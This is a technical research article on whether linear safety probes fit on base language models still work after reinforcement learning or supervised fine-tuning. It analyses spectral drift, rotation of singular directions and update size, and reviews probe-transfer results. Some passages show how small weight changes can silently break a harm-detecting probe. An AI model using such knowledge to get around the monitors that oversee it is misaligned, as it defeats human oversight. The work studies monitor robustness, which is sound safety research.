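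For any orthogonal matrices Q and R, which only rotate or reflect, QWR has the same singular values as W. Replacing W with QWR turns the update ΔW into QΔWR, which can have many more or many fewer non-zero entries than ΔW. But the spectral drift, the Frobenius norm of the update and the principal angles stay the same.

Storing weights in bfloat16 affects their measured singular values far less than it affects the count of changed parameters. Rounding a large Gaussian matrix to bfloat16 changes it by about 0.15% of its Frobenius norm. If the rounding errors behave like isotropic noise, the singular values of a 4096×4096 matrix shift by only about 0.002% of that norm. This shift is negligible compared with the drift of 1% or more in the large SFT runs, but not compared with the 0.0006% reported for RLVR on the 14B model. For the smallest updates, the stored weights may therefore not accurately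 show how far the master copy's singular values moved.

### Which would be the better predictor

Spectral drift doesn't depend on rotations, so it is a better-defined property of a matrix than sparsity. That doesn't make it a better predictor of whether a probe still works, because a rotation can break a probe without changing any singular value, as in the earlier example of a rotated residual stream.

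Orthogonal changes of basis preserve a weight matrix's singular values, but some other changes that leave the model's outputs the same do not. For example, doubling the value matrix V in an attention head and halving the output matrix O doesn't affect the outputs, but it doubles every singular value of V.

The closest evidence on prediction comes from Shenfeld and colleagues, who trained small networks on one image task and measured forgetting as the performance lost on another. KL divergence on the new task explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, the operator norm of the weight change explained 58%, and the size of the activation change explained 52% to 55%. They gave no figure for sparsity, and the operator norm measures the size of the update rather than the drift in W's singular values, so the experiment doesn't compare sparsity with a preserved spectrum. It also didn't involve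 probes.

If every weight is identical in the copy of the model that runs, the activations are identical too, and any probe will give the same scores. An identical spectrum doesn't guarantee this, and neither does leaving most of the weights unchanged. In a 4096×4096 matrix that is 99% unchanged, about 168,000 entries have changed, and the count doesn't measure the size of those changes or their combined effect on the output.

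## What reinforcement learning changes while the spectrum stays

In *ISO*, Zhu and colleagues found that RLVR raised the average accuracy of Qwen3-4B-Base on five mathematics benchmarks from 15.6% to 44.8%. In a shorter run, the model's singular values drifted by less than 0.002%. Either the model is extremely sensitive to tiny changes in its singular values, or the improvement comes mostly from changes in the singular directions.

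### Swapping singular values between checkpoints

To separate the two, Zhu and colleagues took the long RLVR run on the 1.5B model and mixed the old and new singular values while keeping the new directions:

W(α) = U₊ [(1 − α)Σ₀ + αΣ₊] V₊ᵀ

Setting α = 1 gives the trained matrix, while α = 0 keeps the trained directions but restores the singular values from before RLVR. The α = 0 model kept most of the gain from RLVR. The opposite swap, which combined the singular values from RLVR with the directions from before it, produced no comparable gain.

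Like the swaps in the card-game experiments, these results are less surprising than they look, because swapping the singular values moves the matrices only 2–3% as far as training did. Each mixed model is therefore almost identical to the one that supplied its directions. The experiment does show that the gain doesn't depend on a few tiny but critical changes in singular values. A useful control would be to move the trained matrices as far as the swap does, but in random directions. If the gain survived that too, the result would not be specific to singular values.

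### Training the directions alone

Zhu and colleagues also fixed the singular values from the start of training. They wrote each matrix as UΣ₀Vᵀ and trained only U and V. Each training step updates U and V separately, makes their columns perpendicular unit vectors again, and rebuilds the weight matrix. The table compares this method with ordinary AdamW after 400 updates, using the best AdamW learning rate they tested.

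| Model | Before RLVR | AdamW | AdamW on directions only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 13.4% | 28.2% | 29.4% |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 15.6% | 44.8% | 47.0% |

These are corrected figures. In an earlier version of the paper, the code accidentally applied an extra learning-rate adjustment to the directions-only runs but not to the AdamW baseline.

Letting the singular values train as well made little difference. On the 1.7B model, accuracy was 29.6% with trainable singular values and 29.4% with fixed ones. That gap is smaller than the 0.3 to 0.4 points between two runs of the same method with different random seeds, though those runs used a setup with shorter answers.

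RLVR can therefore improve a model without changing its singular values. But fixing the singular values of a 2,048×2,048 matrix removes only one in 2,048 of its degrees of freedom. A fixed spectrum also doesn't guarantee better training. Pion, another optimizer that preserves singular values, beat AdamW at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶ but did worse than the best AdamW setting.

Training only the singular values, with the directions fixed, gave limited improvement. This control is hard to interpret because it trains only 2,048 numbers in such a matrix. The learning rate may also matter. At 10⁻⁶, AdamW can change any number by at most roughly 0.0004 over 400 updates, which is about 2% of a typical entry of U or V but only 0.04% of a singular value of 1. If the control used this rate, its singular values could hardly change. The same limit would help explain why the trainable singular values in the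 1.7B run changed by only 0.0065%.

### The reconstruction test

Perhaps RLVR only rearranges connections among directions that the matrix already uses, or changes directions on one side only. To test this, Zhu and colleagues kept the top 90% of each matrix's singular directions before and after training. They then looked for the closest approximation to the new matrix under four restrictions:

- **Both subspaces fixed:** the new matrix may use only the old input and output subspaces, but may connect them in any way.
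- **Output subspace fixed:** the input side is free.
- **Input subspace fixed:** the output side is free.
- **Spectrum fixed:** the singular values stay the same, and both sets of directions are free.

For each restriction, they divided the remaining error by the size of the change between the old and new matrices. A result of 0% means the approximation captures the whole change, and 100% means it does no better than the old matrix.

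They applied the test to a vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B-Instruct, after two stages of reinforcement learning, one on spatial reasoning and one on robot manipulation. With both subspaces fixed, a median of 87% of the change remained unexplained. Fixing only the output subspace left 45% unexplained, and fixing only the input subspace left 42%. With the spectrum fixed, only 1.8% remained unexplained. The second stage alone showed the same pattern, although it started from a model already trained with reinforcement learning.

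The unexplained 87% is a share of the update, which is a tiny fraction of the matrix, so it is consistent with the small rotations in the earlier measurements. If an update is 0.4% as large as the matrix, 87% of it is about 0.35% of the matrix.

In the earlier diag(10, 1) example, adding 0.1 to both off-diagonal entries turns the top singular vector by only 0.64°. If we apply the same test to just the top direction, fixing both subspaces leaves almost 100% of the change unexplained, fixing one side leaves 71%, and fixing the spectrum leaves 0.7%. Nearly all of the update went into rotation, but the update was small.

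The test also needs a comparison with chance, so the table gives estimated results for small isotropic updates to matrices of different shapes, again with the top 90% of directions kept.

| Matrix | Both subspaces fixed | Output fixed | Input fixed | Spectrum fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 inputs, 2,000 outputs | 43% | 30% | 30% | 2.1% |
| 2,000 inputs, 10,000 outputs | 91% | 90% | 14% | 1.0% |
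| 10,000 inputs, 2,000 outputs | 91% | 14% | 90% | 1.0% |
| Measured median after reinforcement learning | 87% | 45% | 42% | 1.8% |

Near-ties between singular values around the cut-off would raise some of the subspace figures, but the estimates ignore them. A transformer contains matrices of all three shapes, so random updates could produce medians near the measured ones. For example, in a matrix with far more outputs than inputs, most of the output space lies outside the old output subspace, so a random update will mostly fall there.

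The mixture of matrix shapes also explains how the median error can be 87% with both sides fixed when the one-sided medians are only 45% and 42%. For any single matrix, the error with both sides fixed can't exceed the square root of the sum of the squared one-sided errors, which is 62% for errors of 45% and 42%. The medians must therefore combine matrices in which one side changed much more than the other, as the rectangular shapes would produce.

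Keeping only the top 20% of directions gives similar results. Fixing both subspaces left a median of 99% of the change unexplained, compared with 94% to 98% in the same chance estimate. Zhu and colleagues caution that the four restrictions leave different amounts of freedom, so comparing their errors doesn't show which one best explains the change. The test shows that no accurate description of the change can keep either subspace fixed, but it doesn't show that RLVR is biased toward rotating both.

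### Which directions rotate most

The directions with the smallest singular values should generally rotate most. Rotating a direction by a given angle changes the matrix roughly in proportion to that direction's singular value, so a small update can rotate these directions by a large angle. The largest singular values also tend to be further apart, which makes their directions more stable.

Experiments on merging models support this. Zhu and colleagues merged two RLVR models, one trained for code and one for mathematics, by adding both models' rotations to the directions of their shared starting model. They found that the trailing directions were less stable across such models. When they left out the rotations of the last 10% of directions, the merged model's average score rose from 42.0 to 44.4. This is indirect evidence about rotation, because directions can differ between two models even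 if they haven't turned very far in either.

### The singular values of the update

The update has its own SVD:

ΔW = s₁a₁b₁ᵀ + s₂a₂b₂ᵀ + …

The s values are the update's singular values, the a vectors are its output directions, and the b vectors are its input directions. The first term, s₁a₁b₁ᵀ, is a rank-one matrix, so it responds to one input direction and writes to one output direction. After RLVR, s₁ is much larger than the other singular values, but the many smaller ones together still account for almost all of the update's squared norm, according to *On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR*.

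Cai and colleagues, whose earlier work the paper cites, found that a model with only the first component of the update reasons almost as well as the fully trained model. But the procedure, as the paper describes it, first scales this component up to the size of the whole update. If s₁² were 1% of the update's squared norm, this would multiply the component by ten. Without scaling, according to the paper, the component would be too small to have an effect. So a₁ and b₁ seem to identify a useful direction of change, but we can't conclude that the first component, at its actual size, produces most of the reasoning gain.

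In the paper's own experiment, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on an arithmetic puzzle. After every ten steps, they replaced the accumulated update with its first component and continued training from there. This produced lower rewards during training than ordinary GRPO, but only slightly lower test accuracy. They conclude that the rest of the update mostly helps the model fit its training problems.

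Discarding the rest had costs outside mathematics. The researchers extracted the first component once, after training, and compared the result with the full RLVR model:

| Model | Instruction following | General knowledge (MMLU) | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-R1, full update | 78.2 | 74.3 | 77.4 |
| First component only | 74.6 | 71.2 | 73.2 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-DAPO, full update | 53.4 | 86.5 | 86.6 |
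| First component only | 46.7 | 83.4 | 82.2 |

They take these losses as evidence that the tail preserves the model's other abilities. The scaling could also explain the losses, because it makes one direction of change much larger than it is in the trained model. The 7B model with only the first component also scored below the original Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on all three tests. If RLVR training started from that model, the missing tail can't easily explain the lower scores, because the starting model had no RLVR update at all. Testing the first component at its original size, and the tail without it, would help distinguish the two explanations.

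The paper also offers a theoretical reason for the large first component. For a single token, the gradient of a weight matrix is an output-side vector times an input-side vector, which is a rank-one matrix. But the average of many different rank-one matrices can have any rank, and SFT gradients have the same form, so the derivation doesn't explain why one component should dominate after RLVR in particular.

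### One direction through a whole run

Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *You Only Need Minimal RLVR Training*, use "rank-1" in a different sense, to mean that training keeps moving the weights along roughly the same line. They flatten a weight matrix's update at each saved step into one long row, stack the rows from successive steps, and compute the SVD of the resulting table. The top direction is a single pattern of change across every entry of the weight matrix. Folded back into a matrix, that pattern can still have thousands of sizeable singular values.

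They trained three models with GRPO for 500 steps. Replacing each update with its projection onto this one direction preserved nearly all of the accuracy gain. The distance along this direction grew almost linearly with the number of steps, with an R² above 0.98 for most matrices. In one representative matrix, the top direction accounted for 81.4% of the variation within the first five directions.

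That percentage is weaker evidence than it seems, because we should expect one direction to capture much of the path even if training were a random walk. In a random walk with very many dimensions, the top direction would account for about 84% of the variation in the first five, and movement along it would look nearly linear, with an R² of about 0.96.

But we couldn't predict useful future weights from a random walk. Wei and colleagues estimated the direction from the first 75 or 100 steps, fitted a straight line to the movement along it, and extended the line. The table compares the predicted models' scores on MATH, a mathematics benchmark, with those of models trained for all 500 steps.

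| Model | Before RLVR | Steps used | Predicted model | Full RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 48.2% | 75 | 71.6% | 71.5% |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 64.0% | 75 | 85.6% | 85.5% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 73.9% | 100 | 87.4% | 88.5% |

For the two smaller models, accuracy rose by 4 to 6 points as the extrapolation went from step 100 to step 500, so the direction of the early updates remained useful well beyond the observed steps.

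The results depend on the number of early steps used. For the two smaller models, 75 steps worked best of the four choices for predicting step 500. The other three gave 70.4% to 70.9% on the 1.5B model and 83.7% to 85.0% on the 4B model. Predictions further ahead could fail badly. With only 50 observed steps, the 8B model's predicted accuracy at step 1,000 was 22.7%, far below its accuracy before training. The experiments cover only GRPO on mathematics with Qwen models.

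### Why SURGE decomposes updates

If the useful change lies in ΔW, searching the largest directions of W may miss it. In *Does Scaling Reinforcement Learning Really Require More Training?*, Yang, Fan and colleagues (2026) compared searching W with searching ΔW. Their method, SURGE, combines two checkpoints from the same RLVR run, a highly accurate "anchor" and a "donor" that gives shorter answers.

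SURGE subtracts the starting weights from both checkpoints to get their updates, then computes the SVD of the anchor's update. It keeps the part of that update that connects the top input directions to the top output directions and takes everything else from the donor's update. The subtraction matters because both checkpoints consist mostly of the starting weights, so an SVD of the anchor's full matrix would largely describe those shared weights.

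Yang and colleagues used the top 80% of directions on each side for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B. These directions held 95.9% of the anchor update's squared norm when they came from the update, but only 28.5% when they came from the full weight matrix. On AIME 2024, the merged model scored 54.2% with directions from the update and 41.7% with directions from the full weight matrix, compared with 50.8% for the anchor.

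The gain over the anchor is about the size of the sampling error, because AIME 2024 has only 30 questions and each model answered each one four times. The gain is also probably overstated, because the 80% setting had the best AIME 2024 score of the nine tested. The gap between the two kinds of SVD is harder to dismiss, because it was 12.5 points on AIME 2024 and the SVD of the update gave the better model on all nine mathematics benchmarks.

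An isotropic update with entries of similar size in every matrix would put only about 16% of its squared norm in the same part of the weights, compared with 28.5% for this update. The update was therefore more concentrated in W's leading 80% of directions than chance would predict. But that set is far too broad to show whether RLVR avoids the few strongest directions.

The updates are only moderately concentrated in a few directions. In a 7B coding model, the top 10% of the update's directions held 51% of its squared norm. For a random Gaussian update, the figure would be about 31% if the matrix were square and lower for other shapes.

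### How a concentrated update can leave the spectrum unchanged

Suppose a 1,536×1,536 weight matrix W has a Frobenius norm of 50, and RLVR adds an update with a norm of 0.2. The update is 0.4% as large as the matrix, similar to the relative size in the long run on the 1.5B model. In the most concentrated case, the whole update is one rank-one component, 0.2·abᵀ. Assume the directions a and b have no special relation to the singular directions of W.

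To first order, each singular value of W changes by 0.2 × (uₖ·a) × (b·vₖ). Each dot product is typically about 1/√1,536, so a typical change is about 0.0001. Across all 1,536 singular values, the drift is about 0.005, or 0.01% of the matrix's norm. A random update spread over every direction would produce about the same drift.

The original matrix turns an input of length one along b into an output of length about 1.3. The rank-one update changes that output by 0.2, or about 16%. An evenly spread update with the same norm would typically change it by only 0.005, or 0.4%.

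These two updates look the same in the spectrum of W, although one changes the output much more for inputs along b. Real RLVR updates lie between these extremes, with one prominent component and a large tail. How much such an update changes a probe's score depends on how often the model's activations point along b and whether the resulting change reaches the direction the probe reads.

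## What a preserved spectrum implies for a linear probe

### How an update changes a probe's score

Suppose a probe reads the residual stream just after a matrix W, either O or down, has added its output. Training changes W to W + ΔW. If the matrix's input x stays the same, the activation changes by ΔWx and the probe's score changes by

Δs = w·ΔWx

*Why Steering Works* (2026) uses the same equivalence, treating a weight change as a term added to the activation, to describe fine-tuning and activation steering in one framework. (Steering means adding a vector to a model's activations to alter its behaviour.)

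Over many inputs, the mean square of the change is

E[(Δs)²] = wᵀΔW C ΔWᵀw, where C = E[xxᵀ]

C is the second-moment matrix of the inputs, which measures how large they tend to be in each direction. An update changes the score if it maps directions in which the inputs are large to outputs with a component along w. The formula doesn't include the singular values of W or the number of changed entries.

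Suppose the earlier 1,536×1,536 matrix, with a Frobenius norm of 50, receives an update with a norm of 0.2, and w and x have length one. An update spread evenly over all directions typically changes the score by 0.2/1,536, or about 0.00013. The rank-one update 0.2·abᵀ, with b along x and a along w, changes the score by 0.2, which is 1,536 times as much. If a is instead perpendicular to w, the score doesn't change. The spectral drift is about 0.01% in all three cases, as long as a and b have no special relation to W's singular directions.

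Whether a change in the score is large depends on how far apart the classes are along w. Suppose harmful prompts have a mean score of 1 and harmless ones a mean of −1, and the scores in each class follow a Gaussian distribution with a standard deviation of 0.6. The AUC is about 0.99. Three kinds of change can follow:

- **The same shift for every prompt.** This affects a fixed threshold but not the AUC.
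- **A change in the gap between the class means.** This equals w·ΔW(m₊ − m₋), where m₊ and m₋ are the mean inputs for the two classes.
- **Unrelated variation from prompt to prompt.** Variation with a standard deviation of 0.1 barely affects the AUC. With a standard deviation of 0.6, the AUC falls to about 0.95.

The mean square combines all three, so a large value doesn't necessarily mean that the probe ranks prompts worse.

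### The case for the spectrum

If a matrix keeps its singular values and its top input and output subspaces, its strongest outputs keep about the same size and nearly the same directions. A probe that reads a concept from those outputs should still work. Preserved singular values alone don't support this conclusion, because the directions could still change. The spectrum is also a more practical measure of change than the number of changed parameters, which depends heavily on the storage format.

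The best experimental support comes from *Rotation-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026). The method adds a penalty to the SFT loss,

λ‖Uₖᵀ(W − W₀)Vₖ‖_F²

where Uₖ and Vₖ hold the top k output and input directions of W₀. The researchers trained Llama and Qwen models on mathematics with k = 768. The top subspaces rotated less than under ordinary SFT, and the average hidden states (activations) stayed closer to the base model's. The loss also seems unusually sensitive to these directions. In the first attention layer, the connections between the top input and output directions that make up 5% of the matrix carried about 20% of the squared gradient.

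However, the penalty also restricts the size of the update. When k covers every direction, it becomes an ordinary penalty on distance from the starting weights. Showing that the principal directions matter, rather than the size of the update, would require a comparison with a penalty on random directions that allows an equally large update. The penalty also applies only to connections among the top 768 directions, so it doesn't directly prevent that whole subspace from rotating towards the remaining directions.

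The hidden-state evidence comes from plots of the two directions in which the states vary most, so it could miss changes in other directions. Distance between hidden states also doesn't measure lost ability. On Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a variant of SFT called DFT, which weights each token's gradient by the token's probability, moved the hidden states especially far. But it lost 3.5 points on benchmarks outside mathematics, less than the penalized model (4.6) or ordinary SFT (6.2).

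### Counterexamples in both directions

Let W₀ = diag(10, 1, 1), and let the probe read the second output coordinate, so that its score is x₂. Suppose x₂ is 1 for harmful prompts and −1 for harmless ones, while x₃ is unrelated to harm. The probe's AUC is 1 before training. The table shows the effect of four changes to the matrix.

| Change to W₀ | New singular values | NSS | Size of update, relative to W₀ | New score | New AUC |
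|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotate the last two output coordinates by 90° | 10, 1, 1 | 0% | 20% | −x₃ | 0.5 |
| Change the second diagonal entry to −1 | 10, 1, 1 | 0% | 20% | −x₂ | 0 |
| Multiply the matrix by 1.1 | 11, 1.1, 1.1 | 10% | 10% | 1.1x₂ | 1 |
| Change the first diagonal entry to 5 | 5, 1, 1 | 50% | 50% | x₂ | 1 |

The first two changes preserve every singular value and the top direction, but either one makes the probe fail. After the rotation, the probe reads the third coordinate instead of the second. The sign change is also sparse, affecting only one of the nine entries, but it makes the probe rank every harmless prompt above every harmful one.

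The last two change the spectrum but not the probe's ranking. Multiplying the matrix by 1.1 changes every singular value by 10% and gives κ_spec its maximum value, but it also multiplies every score by 1.1, so their order stays the same. If uniform rescaling caused a large part of the spectral drift that *ISO* reports for SFT, the drift would overstate the danger to probes.

Rescaling one matrix in a real model can change how a probe ranks prompts, because the matrix's output is only one term in the residual stream. Suppose prompt A gets 3.05 points of its probe score from other matrices and 1 from this one, while prompt B gets 2 from each. A scores higher, 4.05 to 4, but scaling this matrix up by 10% puts B ahead, 4.2 to 4.15.

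A probe can also still work after some rotation. Tsatsos calculates the loss in performance when the direction between the class means turns by an angle θ and nothing else changes. If the classes are round Gaussian clouds of equal size, the old probe's separation is cos θ times that of a probe fitted to the new direction. If the new probe would have an AUC of 0.95, the old one has about 0.947 after a 10° rotation and 0.92 after 30°.

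### Concepts in directions with small gains

The updates in the table are much larger, relative to the matrix, than the 0.4% of the long RLVR run. But even a small update can reverse a singular component if the component's gain is low enough, because changing the sign of a component with gain σ takes an update of norm 2σ. In the 1,536×1,536 matrix, a 0.4% update has a norm of about 0.2, so it could reverse any one component with a gain of up to about 0.1 without changing the spectrum. The root-mean-square gain in this matrix is about 1.3, so a gain of 0.1 is small but not negligible.

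I know of no evidence that RLVR concentrates its updates in this way. An evenly spread update would do much less damage, but it would still affect directions with small gains proportionally more. With a norm of 0.2, it would change the matrix's response along any output direction by about 0.005, which is 0.05% of a gain of 10 but 5% of a gain of 0.1.

Probes may well read directions like these. If two Gaussian classes share the covariance matrix S, the best linear probe has w proportional to S⁻¹(μ₊ − μ₋), where μ₊ and μ₋ are the class means of the activations. The inverse gives more weight to directions in which activations vary little. For example, suppose an activation has two independent coordinates:

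| Coordinate | Gap between class means | Standard deviation | Relative weight in the best probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | 10 | 1 |
| Second | 0.2 | 0.1 | 1,000 |

The probe relies almost entirely on the second coordinate. If training makes each coordinate vary by an extra 0.1 from prompt to prompt, the activation moves by only about 1.4% of its typical length, but the extra variation in the second coordinate is as large as that coordinate's original standard deviation.

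Practical probes don't use this exact formula, and regularization limits how large their weights can become. But Tsatsos divides each coordinate by its standard deviation before fitting, so a coordinate with little variation can still have a large effect on the probe's output.

If the claim that RLVR learns "off the principals" were correct, it would therefore help only probes that read dominant outputs. Probes that read other directions would benefit little, because a random update already puts almost all of its squared norm outside the principal directions. The small size of the update protects these probes instead.

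### Update size as a common cause

The size of an update limits the spectral drift and, where the singular values have a gap, the rotation of the principal directions. It also limits the change in the score:

|w·ΔWx| ≤ ‖w‖ · ‖ΔW‖₂ · ‖x‖

A small enough update therefore keeps all three nearly unchanged, and none of them needs to cause the others.

Across many RLVR and SFT checkpoints, we should expect probes to fail more often where the spectrum has drifted further, even if drift itself does no harm, because the SFT checkpoints usually have much larger updates. In the 14B comparison from *ISO*, for example, update size accounted for most of the difference in drift. A fair test would compare updates with the same Frobenius norm but different values of ρ, the share of the movement that goes into the singular values. If probes worked equally well at high and low ρ, knowing the spectral drift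 would not improve a prediction of probe failure based on update size.

Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) provide evidence in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* that distance from the starting weights matters. They trained small transformers on an artificial grammar, then fine-tuned them on text that used only half of its rules. The models soon stopped using the other half, but their internal representations of those rules lasted for many times more training steps.

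Luo and colleagues then varied the learning rate, η. The time the behaviour took to change was proportional to 1/η, as expected if successive updates pointed the same way. The time the representations took to change was proportional to 1/η², as expected if random steps were accumulating. The distance from the starting weights followed the same pattern late in training, and so did the results of a linear probe.

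The strongest evidence comes from an intervention in which Luo and colleagues added a pull towards the starting weights. The models still stopped producing the deleted rules, but the pull delayed the loss of the representations and could prevent it. Ordinary weight decay, which pulls the weights towards zero, could speed up that loss.

If the same scaling applied to RLVR, its low learning rates would protect probes considerably. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, random steps would need 3,000 updates to move the weights as far as 30 updates at 10⁻⁵. But the experiments used SFT, mostly on small models, and RLVR updates may not behave like random steps. Wei and colleagues found that RLVR keeps moving the weights along roughly the same line, in which case it would need only about 300 updates to move them that far.

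Two updates with the same norm can have very different effects on a probe, as the example with a factor of 1,536 shows. Shenfeld and colleagues also found that the size of an update alone was an imperfect predictor of forgetting in their image experiment.

### Changes across layers

The formula so far covers one matrix with a fixed input. In a full model, every earlier layer also changes, so the matrix receives a different input. *Preventing Safety Drift in Large Language Models* (2026) separates the two effects for a layer with output f(Wh), where h is the layer's input and f is a nonlinear function applied to each coordinate. To first order, the output changes by

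f′(W₀h₀) ⊙ (ΔWh₀ + W₀Δh)

where ⊙ means multiplication entry by entry. The first term in the brackets is the new weights' effect on the old input. The second is the old weights' effect on the change inherited from earlier layers. The approximation leaves out ΔWΔh, which is small if both changes are small.

The spectrum of W₀ affects the inherited part because its largest singular value limits how much the matrix can amplify Δh. If training preserves the spectrum, this limit stays the same. But the limit doesn't determine whether the amplified change lies along w.

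A rough calculation shows how these changes might add up in a model with 16 layers, where attention and the MLP each add to the residual stream once per layer, making 32 contributions. Suppose the contributions have the same length and point in unrelated directions, and each changes by 0.4% of its length. If the changes also point in unrelated directions, the total changes by about 0.4% of its length. If they all point the same way, it changes by about 2.3%. Tsatsos compared four models trained by reinforcement learning with their base models on the same prompts and found activation differences of 0.6% to 1.8%. This range may fall between the two estimates by coincidence, because the 0.4% figure comes from a different model and the calculation ignores changes that layers inherit from earlier ones.

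After SFT, activations can move much further, especially in later layers. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) compares Gemma 3 1B before and after training on a language-inference task. The cosine similarity between old and new activations was 0.996 at layer 7 (an angle of about 5°) and 0.960 at layer 22 (about 16°). The larger shift at layer 22 is consistent with changes accumulating across layers, although the later layers' own weights may also have changed more.

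A high cosine similarity can hide large changes if a few coordinates are much larger than the rest. If one coordinate is 100 and the others together have length 10, the others could turn by 90° and the cosine similarity would still be 0.99. A probe that reads one of the smaller coordinates could fail completely.

### Normalization and matrices that act together

Many current models normalize the residual stream before each attention or MLP step, dividing the vector by the root mean square of its coordinates, so a change in one coordinate affects all the others. If the vector (100, 1) becomes (110, 1), the second coordinate is about 9% smaller after normalization, even though it is still 1 in the stream. *GRPO Training Dynamics for Small Language Models* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning changed the normalization parameters little and mostly altered the attention and MLP matrices.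 But normalization can still spread the effects of those changes across coordinates.

The MLP's matrices also act together. Adila, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts*, show how small changes to all three combine. Let W_g, W_u and W_d be the gate, up and down matrices, φ the nonlinear function, and a_g = W_gh and a_u = W_uh the outputs of the gate and up matrices. The MLP's output then changes by approximately

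ΔW_d m + W_d[φ′(a_g) ⊙ a_u ⊙ (ΔW_g h) + φ(a_g) ⊙ (ΔW_u h)]

where m = φ(a_g) ⊙ a_u is the vector that the down matrix receives. Only the first term has the simple form ΔWx. Changes to the gate and up matrices pass through the old down matrix, and their effect depends on the input. For instance, where a_u is zero, a small change to the gate has no first-order effect.

Attention is a clearer example of why we can't judge matrices separately. The earlier rotation of the value matrix V within an attention head doesn't affect a probe on the residual stream if the output matrix O cancels it. If O doesn't change, the head adds a different output to the residual stream and the probe may fail, even though V and O have the same singular values in both cases.

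Running the updated model on the same prompts gives the exact change in the score. This is simpler than extending the score formula to every matrix and layer, which would require all the weight changes and the base model's activations throughout the network.

### When the model writes different text

The formulas also assume that both models process the same text. That is true when a probe is applied only to a user's first prompt, but not when it monitors the model's own answers. RLVR is meant to change those answers, and even a small weight change can alter an early token, after which the rest of the answer may differ too.

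Let y₀ be the base model's answer and y₊ the trained model's, and let h₀(y) and h₊(y) be the two models' activations when they read a text y. The difference in the probe's score has two parts:

w·[h₊(y₊) − h₀(y₀)] = w·[h₊(y₊) − h₀(y₊)] + w·[h₀(y₊) − h₀(y₀)]

The first part is the difference between the two models on the same text. The second is the difference between two texts in the base model, and it can be large even when the weights have barely changed.

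Suppose a probe for uncertainty gives high scores to phrases such as "let me check that again". If RLVR makes the model check its work more often, the average score will rise, even if the model represents each phrase exactly as before. The probe might also become less accurate if these phrases used to appear mostly in uncertain answers but now appear in confident ones too.

The same problem affects studies of what reinforcement learning changes inside a model. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) tracks changes with a sparse autoencoder, which describes activations using a dictionary of features. The paper applies the same dictionary to every checkpoint and measures how each feature's average activation changes. It also checks whether a feature responds to formatting, such as line breaks and LaTeX symbols, or to the content of the problem. This check matters because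 a model that writes more LaTeX will activate a LaTeX feature more often, even if the way it represents LaTeX hasn't changed.

Running both models on the trained model's answers isolates the effect of the weights, and running the base model on both models' answers isolates the effect of the text. In a conversation with several turns, even a probe that reads only the prompt may need both tests, because the prompt includes the model's earlier answers.

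## What happens when base-model probes are applied to trained checkpoints

Several researchers have fitted a probe on one checkpoint and applied it, unchanged, to a later one. Most of these tests involve SFT rather than reinforcement learning, and the probe's accuracy on the later checkpoint ranges from undiminished to near chance.

### Distilled and instruction-tuned models

Tsatsos applied the probe from each of four base models to two of that model's successors. The first was a DeepSeek-R1 distilled model, which DeepSeek made from the base model by SFT on 800,000 samples, with no reinforcement learning. The second was the chat model that the base model's developer released.

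Tsatsos trained the probes to separate safe from unsafe requests in XSTest, a set of 450 prompts. Its safe prompts are written to contain alarming words, as in "How can I kill a Python process?", so detecting those words isn't enough. Tsatsos divided the prompts into eight groups, each containing safe and unsafe prompts with the same kind of alarming wording, and tested each probe on a group left out of its training. Tsatsos also tested the probes on OR-Bench, a set of toxic prompts and benign ones that sound harmful, none of which were used in training.

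Tsatsos also measured how far training rotated the "safety direction", the vector from the mean activation for safe prompts to the mean activation for unsafe prompts.

| Base model | Successor | Rotation | AUC change, XSTest | AUC change, OR-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Distilled | 34.9° | −0.003 | −0.010 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Instruction-tuned | 33.6° | −0.006 | +0.016 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Distilled | 35.1° | −0.011 | +0.042 |
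| Llama-3.1-8B | Instruction-tuned | 24.2° | +0.017 | +0.024 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Distilled | 31.2° | +0.003 | +0.011 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Instruction-tuned | 17.4° | +0.027 | +0.053 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Distilled | 30.5° | +0.010 | −0.015 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Instruction-tuned | 17.1° | +0.006 | +0.011 |

These changes are small relative to the probes' AUCs on the base models, which were 0.88 to 0.93 on XSTest. They are also uncertain, since the 95% intervals for the distilled models include losses of up to 0.045 on XSTest. Tsatsos warns that these intervals are too narrow because the eight tests share most of their training prompts. Losses on some kinds of prompts can also be larger than the average. When Tsatsos fixed the probe's layer in advance, the Llama probe's AUC on prompts about historical events fell by 0.125 after distillation.

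On OR-Bench, the base-model AUCs were only 0.67 to 0.84, while a classifier given only the prompt's text reached 0.64. The Llama probe, at 0.67, barely beat the text classifier, so its continued performance on that benchmark is weak evidence that the model's representation of harm stayed the same.

The probes also raised more false alarms on the distilled models, even though their AUC stayed about the same. At the unchanged default threshold, they flagged 29% to 42% of the benign but alarming OR-Bench prompts on the base models, and 38% to 68% on the distilled models.

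Tsatsos concludes that rotation does not predict the change in AUC. The largest rotations, of 30° to 35°, lowered AUC by at most 0.011 on XSTest. But across the eight rows of the table, the correlation between rotation and AUC change is about −0.78 on XSTest and −0.37 on OR-Bench. Most of this correlation comes from gains after small rotations rather than losses after large ones, and instruction tuning also made the two classes easier to separate. None of the eight rows shows a clear failure, so we can't tell from these data which measurement would predict one.

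Tsatsos built 38 control directions from labels unrelated to safety, such as whether a prompt begins with "How". Distillation rotated them by similar amounts, so the rotation wasn't specific to safety.

### Why the angle overstates the loss

A probe's separation is the distance between the class means divided by the spread within each class. Under the round-cloud assumption described earlier, an old probe's separation should be cos θ times a new probe's, where θ is the angle between the two probes. For the distilled models, the angles predict that the old probes keep 82% to 86% of the new probes' separation. They actually kept 88% to 98%.

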